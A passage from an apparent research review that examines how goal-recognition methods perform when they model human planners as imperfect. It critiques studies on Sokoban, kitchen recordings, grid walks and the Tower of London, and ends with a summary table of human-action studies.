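The matched model helped a great deal, but the rough one gave worse results than ignoring time. Using timing only to break ties prevented this harm but also lost part of the matched model's gain. In a separate test on stacking blocks, timing improved the true goal's average rank by 0.86 places when a quarter of the plan was visible, and by only 0.03 when all of it was.

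Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the matched model generated the data, so its success belongs on the diagonal of the grid. The rough model is more interesting because it approximated the same actor and still made the recogniser less accurate. In the domain where an intruder attacks computer servers, even the matched model reduced accuracy, and the true goal's average rank worsened from 1.99 to 3.16. A matched model shouldn't hurt under exact Bayesian inference, so the likely cause is the improvised rule for adding the two kinds of evidence.

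Zhang and colleagues tested whether the timing model was close enough to people by asking 50 participants to solve 24 puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes to marked places. The first move was forced, so only the time before it could reveal which of four goals the person had. With timing, the true goal ranked 1.75 on average, against 2.5 by chance. This is good evidence that the model captures something about human planning. But the analysis has one result per puzzle instead of one per person, and they note that people's times vary a lot, so a single person's pause may be much less informative.

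### The actor's goal or the observer's guess

A recogniser can aim to find the actor's true goal or to predict what a human observer would guess, and the best model for one may be poor at the other. Zhang and colleagues also tested observers by showing the same 50 people pairs of three-move sequences that differed only in whether the last move took half a second or three seconds. After the long pause, people were more likely to infer the harder of two goals, but on average they still thought the easy one more likely, while the timing-based recogniser rated the hard one more likely. The researchers had designed the moves themselves, so there was no actor's goal to check either answer against.

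In January 2022, Treger and Kaminka published a reanalysis of a 2018 experiment in which the true goals were known. Thirty people watched a robot arm move towards one of two objects and pressed a key as soon as they thought they knew which. The arm followed 14 paths, from straight to very curved. For each object, people responded fastest to the path that stayed farthest from the other object. One of these two paths was the shortest possible, and the other was the least efficient of the paths to its object.

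Treger and Kaminka ran several recognisers on a simulation of the same paths and compared the recognisers' convergence points with people's average response times. Three cost-based methods, including versions of the Ramírez and Geffner formula and the cost ratio, had identical convergence points, which explained 39% of the variation in human times. For one of the two objects, these methods converged early on the right answer for every path, while people's times varied. A hybrid recogniser that also compared the movement with a library of known paths explained 69% of the variation, and 80% when Treger and Kaminka removed the path being tested from the library.

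The hesitation that made the hybrid resemble people is a disadvantage when the aim is to find the true goal quickly. On one path that Treger and Kaminka show in detail, the hybrid kept returning to an even split long after the cost-based methods had settled on the correct object. The hybrid is the better guide for designing a robot whose movements people can interpret, though only a tentative one, because the comparison has just 14 data points. The library also contained the experiment's own paths, which Treger and Kaminka suggest people had learned during the session.

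## What tests on real human actions show

A simulated actor has whatever bias its programmer gave it, so simulations cannot show how often people have that bias or how much it affects their actions. To find out, researchers need recordings of people whose goals they know. Several studies have collected such recordings, but very few have used them to compare two recognisers that differ only in their planner model.

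### Two beers and a trip to the bathroom

*Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues, 2023) begins with an invented example. Someone in a smart flat twice fetches a beer and drinks it in front of the television, then walks through the kitchen and hallway to the bathroom. The candidate goals are preparing a meal, watching television, taking a shower and using the toilet, with equal priors. The recogniser is given the 28 actions up to the end of the second beer, then the last six one at a time.

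The Ramírez and Geffner method and goal mirroring gave identical results. The table compares them with a hybrid recogniser that also uses learned statistics.

| Final actions observed | Planner: toilet | Planner: shower | Hybrid: toilet | Hybrid: shower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.319 | 0.319 | 0.323 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0.431 | 0.283 |
| 4 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.474 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.710 | 0.165 |
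| 6 | 0.880 | 0.119 | 0.785 | 0.091 |

With the planner alone, the toilet and the shower stay tied at 0.495 until the person reaches the toilet, which is too late for most help. The beers make almost no difference. When Wilken and colleagues hid the first 28 actions, the two goals were still tied at the same point, at 0.491. Drinking beer is not a necessary step towards either goal, so it adds the same cost to both and cancels out.

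This example does not call for a biased planner model, because the person plans well and the beers served an earlier purpose. The recogniser is missing the fact that people who have just drunk two beers often need the toilet, which a better prior could supply. If the prior made the toilet nine times as likely as the shower after two beers, the standard method would give the toilet a probability of about 0.89 after the fourth action.

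The hybrid gets this knowledge from a naive Bayes model, which learns how often each fact about the world holds when people pursue each goal, and treats the facts as independent. It then takes a weighted average:

P(g | O) = w · P_learned(g | current state) + (1 − w) · P_planner(g | O).

Wilken and colleagues had no training data for the beer example, so they set the learned model's numbers by hand, with w = 0.5. The hybrid ranks the toilet highest from the first of the final actions, but mainly because the shower's probability falls. It gives the toilet a barely higher probability than the planner does at first, and a lower one later.

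Averaging is a weak way to combine the two sets of probabilities. The figures imply that after the fourth action the learned model alone gave a probability of about 0.45 to the toilet, 0.23 to the shower and 0.32 to watching television, although the person had long since left the sofa. Multiplying the two sets would rule out television and raise the toilet to 0.67. This assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent given the goal, which is only roughly true here.

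### Cooks in a kitchen

The main test used recordings of up to 36 people in a laboratory kitchen, making brownies, eggs, a sandwich, a salad or a pizza. The average length of a recording ranged from 58 actions for a sandwich to 111 for brownies. Wilken and colleagues tried both planning methods with β = 1, four kinds of learned model, and two hybrids.

Goal mirroring was more accurate than the Ramírez and Geffner method except at the very start. The Ramírez and Geffner method became less accurate once it was given more than 20% of the actions, mainly because of the planning software. The kitchen has 3,411 possible actions, and the planner often found a poor plan or none within the limit of 340 seconds per problem.

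The experiment doesn't establish that the planning methods struggled because people aren't perfectly rational, although the paper's abstract gives that as the reason. Hard planning problems explain part of the difficulty, and different recipes may begin in similar ways. Running the same recognisers on efficient plans for the five recipes would have shown how much of the difficulty came from how the cooks acted.

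Among the learned models, naive Bayes did as well as more complex ones. It was more accurate than goal mirroring for roughly the first 10% to 20% of a recording, and less accurate after that. The weighted hybrid was about as accurate as the better of the two throughout. It outperformed both most clearly between 3% and 30% of the way through a recording, when trained on three to seven recordings. Recognizing the goal this early is useful for an assistant because the person still has part of the task left to do.

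With five training recordings, the learned model's weight in the hybrid falls from 0.48 at the start to 0.26 after 22 observed actions and almost zero after 60. Wilken and colleagues chose the settings that control this decline by searching for the values that performed best. If that search included the test recordings, the results overstate the hybrid's performance.

Their scoring rule also favours it. An answer counted as correct only if the true goal was the single most probable one, so a tie scored nothing. They argue that an assistant faced with a tie has to pick at random, but a random pick between two tied goals is right half the time. Cost-based recognisers often produce ties early on, so the rule exaggerates the early advantage of any method that breaks them.

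### Imperfect planning or familiar situations?

The hybrid's planner model still assumes an efficient actor. Its learned part has no planner model and uses only the current state of the kitchen, not the order of the actions that led to it. So the hybrid does not model imperfect planning caused by limited search, temptation or forgetting.

The learned model may still pick up some of the results of imperfect planning. Every kitchen recording covers a single recipe, so there is nothing like the two beers beforehand. After two or three actions, the model can use only what people fetched or opened first. Some of those choices follow from the recipe, and the planner can work them out too. The rest could be habit, such as getting out the mixing bowl before the eggs when both orders are equally efficient, or unnecessary actions that are more common with some recipes than others.

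It is unclear whether human habits explain the hybrid's early advantage. A simple test would be to train the naive Bayes model on efficient plans for the five recipes instead of on human recordings. If the hybrid kept its early advantage, human habits could not be the reason for it. If the advantage disappeared, the next step would be to find out which habits mattered.

Wilken and colleagues also extended the kitchen to ten recipes and tested a logistics domain, where the hybrid again did well. They generated the additional data with software that mixes efficient steps with random ones and makes some of the random actions more likely for certain goals. By design, these data contain the kind of pattern the learned model is meant to detect.

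### Walkers on a grid

Kasumba and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of human actions with known goals. In their first experiment, 200 online workers each played 15 games on a 6-by-6 grid, walking from a start to a goal around blocked cells. A neural network was trained on the games of 160 workers to predict the next move. For 20 workers who were not in its training data, it correctly predicted 84.2% of moves, compared with 71.3% for a model in which people take a shortest path.

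Kasumba and colleagues conclude that human behaviour "deviates significantly from optimality". The network's 71.3% accuracy is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a grid usually offers several shortest paths. If the network predicts one of two equally good moves and people split evenly between them, it is wrong half the time even if everyone takes a shortest path. Such ties at 58% of moves would explain all of its errors. In that case, the network would have learned which shortest paths people prefer, which is useful for goal recognition but doesn't show that people act suboptimally.

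On the other hand, the amount of data suggests that people wandered a lot. The 160 workers played 2,400 games and made about 70,000 decisions, or 29 per game, on a grid where no goal is more than ten steps away unless blocked cells force a detour. Either many people took very roundabout routes, or the dataset includes some decisions more than once.

The second experiment was about design. Earlier work had allowed for imperfect actors only in a limited way: Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, assumed that an actor's policy contains at most a fixed number of suboptimal actions, and tested this on benchmark problems. Kasumba and colleagues instead used their network of human behaviour to decide which cells to block or unblock, so that people heading for different goals would separate sooner. They assigned another 200 workers to one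 of four versions of 30 grids:

- the original grids
- grids redesigned by a simple greedy search that used the human model
- grids redesigned by their own method, assuming efficient walkers
- grids redesigned by their own method, using the human model.

The last version worked best on both measures. Pairs of workers with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian recogniser identified goals most accurately from the early part of a walk. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of the behaviour model on the *design*, and the result comes from real people's behaviour. Its practical use is limited because the budget allowed up to 20 changes on a grid of 36 cells, and few people would accept that much rearrangement of a kitchen.

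The comparison doesn't show that the human model improves *recognition*, because the recogniser used that model for all four versions. This may also have favoured the grids designed with the same model, but those grids also did better on the count of shared moves, which doesn't depend on the recogniser.

The missing comparison could use the second experiment's data, which include up to 6,000 walks with known goals. Running both the learned recogniser and a shortest-path recogniser with a fitted β on these walks would measure how much the human model adds. The data could not be used to test for temptation, however, because each worker's screen showed only their own goal and displayed the other one as a blocked cell.

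### Sokoban players as actors and observers

Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky followed their 2023 work on thinking times in the box-pushing game Sokoban with a larger study, *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024). Participants first tried to solve puzzles themselves, then judged someone else's goal. The researchers recruited 100 participants and excluded five for abnormal responses. Nine of the 23 puzzles were impossible, and players could press a button to give up.

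The solving phase tested the adaptive lookahead planner, a version of the 2023 study's model, which searches longer when its two best moves look almost equally good.

| | People | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Made the move expected for their goal | 88% | 82% |
| Thinking time, easy goal | 2.8 s | 1.4 s |
| Thinking time, harder goal | 7.8 s | 8.2 s |
| Thinking time, one good path | 5.9 s | 5.7 s |
| Thinking time, two competing paths | 6.8 s | 7.0 s |
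| Steps before giving up on an impossible puzzle | 15 | 36 |

The researchers scaled the planner's search steps to make its total time match people's, so only the pattern of times is informative, and that pattern is close to people's. The planner keeps searching for much longer than people do on impossible puzzles, although paid participants in an online study may give up sooner than people who care about the outcome.

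The researchers built a planner model directly from these human solutions. For each goal, they calculated the share of people who made each move at the key step, and the mean and spread of their thinking times. They compared this model with the adaptive planner and the Ramírez and Geffner method.

They also replaced the usual equal priors with one that favours easy goals. The difficulty of a goal is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, with the length capped at 26, and impossible goals get the maximum. With two goals, the prior for each is the other's share of the total difficulty. If one goal is 5 steps away and the other 20, the difficulties are 10 and 25, and the easy goal has a prior of 25/35, or 0.71. This rule correlated at 0.91 with the judgements people made on 20 maps before seeing any actions.

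The easy-goal prior with the adaptive planner, using actions only, best fitted people's judgements. The choice of planner model mattered much more than the choice of prior. The Ramírez and Geffner method did substantially worse, but the researchers had designed two of the three kinds of map so that actions would be uninformative under an efficient-planner model, which made this result likely.

These results concern observers judging staged actions, so they cannot show whether a recogniser would identify a real actor's goal. The adaptive planner matched the observers' judgments at least as well as the record of what people had done did. The easy-goal prior also fit the observers' judgments, but it would not have helped to recognise the solvers' goals, because the researchers had assigned them. If the 5-step and 20-step goals are equally common, using the 0.71 prior before any action gives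 an expected log loss of 0.79, against 0.69 for equal priors.

The solving data could have supported a test on actors. On the maps where the key move distinguishes the goals, 88% of people made the expected move, so a recogniser that followed that move would be right about 88% of the time. An efficient planner model would presumably follow it too. A biased model would have more room to improve recognition on the other maps, where efficient planning does little to distinguish the goals.

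### The Tower of London

Zhang (2024), in *Planning and Goal Recognition in Humans and Machines*, tested planner models on the Tower of London, a task in which the goal is known and only the planning is in question. The player moves three coloured balls between three pegs of different heights to match a target arrangement. Each of 239 participants solved 39 problems from a set of 117 that need four to seven moves. Zhang told 130 of the participants to work out a full plan before moving and gave the other 109 no such instruction.

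The instruction made people think for about 11 seconds longer before the first move. They chose an optimal first move 61% of the time instead of 44%, and needed 1.16 fewer moves on average. A recogniser fitted to people in one setting may therefore be wrong about the same people when they are in a hurry or have less reason to be careful.

Zhang compared the adaptive planner with planners that look a fixed number of moves ahead, three standard planners that search for a complete solution, and an older cognitive model called 4CAPS. The adaptive planner predicted first moves best, both for people told to plan and for the others. The next best planner looked four moves ahead for the first group and three for the second. The standard planners did worse than random guessing, even for people who had been asked to plan the way those planners do.

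That last result is partly an effect of the scoring. Most of the planners predict a single move. Zhang gave that move 95% of the probability and spread the other 5% over all the available moves. Suppose there are three possible moves, and people choose the planner's move 61% of the time and split the rest evenly. The planner's average log loss is 1.62, against 1.10 for guessing. Giving its move a probability of 0.61 would reduce the loss to 0.94. The standard planners' predictions were overconfident, and versions with a fitted amount of noise would have made a fairer comparison. The adaptive planner already chooses its moves by a noisy rule.

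The results for thinking times were less consistent. The adaptive planner best predicted the thinking times of people told to plan, but it was only slightly better than A*, a standard planner. Their BIC scores, which reward fit and penalise complexity, differed by 4, equivalent to odds of about 7 to 1 in favour of the adaptive planner. For the other participants, a simple description of how the balls were spread over the pegs at the start predicted thinking times better than any planner. This second group more closely resembles people going about their day, and Zhang concludes that none of the models explains it well.

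### The closest to a clean comparison

The colour game that Jacob and colleagues analysed in 2023 comes closest to providing the test that the other studies lack. People produced the descriptions, and the data include the colour each speaker meant. The main recognisers differed in whether they modelled imperfect descriptions as the result of random noise or of limited reasoning. Modelling limited reasoning made almost no difference to accuracy, and the gaps were within the margin of error of about one point.

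The inferred limits were plausible. The weakest players appeared to be purely literal speakers and the stronger ones a mixture, with some thinking about how the listener would interpret them. When Jacob and colleagues grouped rounds by difficulty, they found signs of this reasoning only in the hardest.

Modelling people's limits added so little because every version contained a network trained on people's descriptions, with all three colours as input. The network could learn from examples alone that people call a purple patch "blue" when another patch might also pass for purple. On its own, it did almost as well as the best version. Once a recogniser has learned what people typically do, modelling their limits explicitly may add little. It could help more when training data are scarce or the situation is new, but this experiment tested neither case.

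The Lunar Lander test by Hong and colleagues (2022) also changed only the planner model. But the same imitation policy that improved the estimate had generated the landings, so the final model matched the actor exactly and an improvement was to be expected.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have not filled the gap. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares the probabilities that two models, a limited "Intuitive Gamer" and a deeper "Expert Gamer", assign to the moves people played. The models explained one kind of decision, whether to accept a draw, about equally well. Both predict actions in games whose aims are known, so the study does not test goal inference.

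The newest methods for biased or suboptimal actors are still tested in simulation. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) used trained driving agents, and Elhadad and colleagues (2026) used artificial routes and robot movements. No study from either year appears to have compared a biased and an unbiased planner model on human actions with known goals.

The table covers the human-action studies discussed here and in earlier sections. A "yes" in the last column means that the goals were known, people produced the actions, and the study compared recognisers that differed only in whether their planner model included a systematic limit or bias.

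| Study | People and task | Comparison | Result | Isolates a biased planner model's effect on goal recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues (2018) | 12, Lunar Lander | Help based on believed physics, or no help | Many more safe landings | No |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2020) | 5, mazes and Block Words | None | True goal first in 79% and 73% of cases | No |
| Farrell and Ware (2020) | 33 sequences from a police training game | Recogniser and trained raters | True goals unknown | No |
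| Le and colleagues (2021) | 30, map routes; 40, Ticket to Ride | Fixed and self-adjusting β | Self-adjusting slightly worse or equal | No, varies confidence only |
| Hong and colleagues (2022) | 10, Lunar Lander | Mixtures of near-optimal and imitation policies | More human-like model, smaller error | Partly, a copy of the people produced the landings |
| Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) | Prediction of human actions | Prior over policies and imitation learning | Similar accuracy with far less data | No, predicts actions |
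| Jacob and colleagues (2023), colours | 948 two-player games | Limited reasoning and random noise | 84.0% and 83.9%; 82.7% and 83.5% | Yes, with almost no gain |
| Jacob and colleagues (2023), chess | Recorded human games | Limited search and adjustable exploration | Gains of about 0.3 to 0.5 points | No, predicts moves |
| Wilken and colleagues (2023) | Up to 36, cooking | Efficient planner, learned statistics, and both | Hybrid best early on | No |
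| Zhang and colleagues (2023) | 50, Sokoban | With and without thinking time | Average rank 1.75 and 2.5 | No, adds a kind of evidence |
| Kasumba and colleagues (2024), moves | 200, grid walks | Shortest path and learned model | 71% and 84% of moves predicted | No, predicts moves |
| Kasumba and colleagues (2024), redesign | 200, grid walks | Grids designed for efficient or human walkers | Human model gave the most revealing grids | No, isolates its effect on design |
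| *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024) | 95, Sokoban | Efficient planner, adaptive planner and human data | Adaptive planner fitted observers best | No, scored against observers |
| Zhang (2024) | 239, Tower of London | Adaptive, fixed-depth and standard planners | Adaptive best on first moves | No, predicts moves and times |
| *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) | Players of new games | Limited and deeper search | Similar on draw decisions | No, predicts actions |
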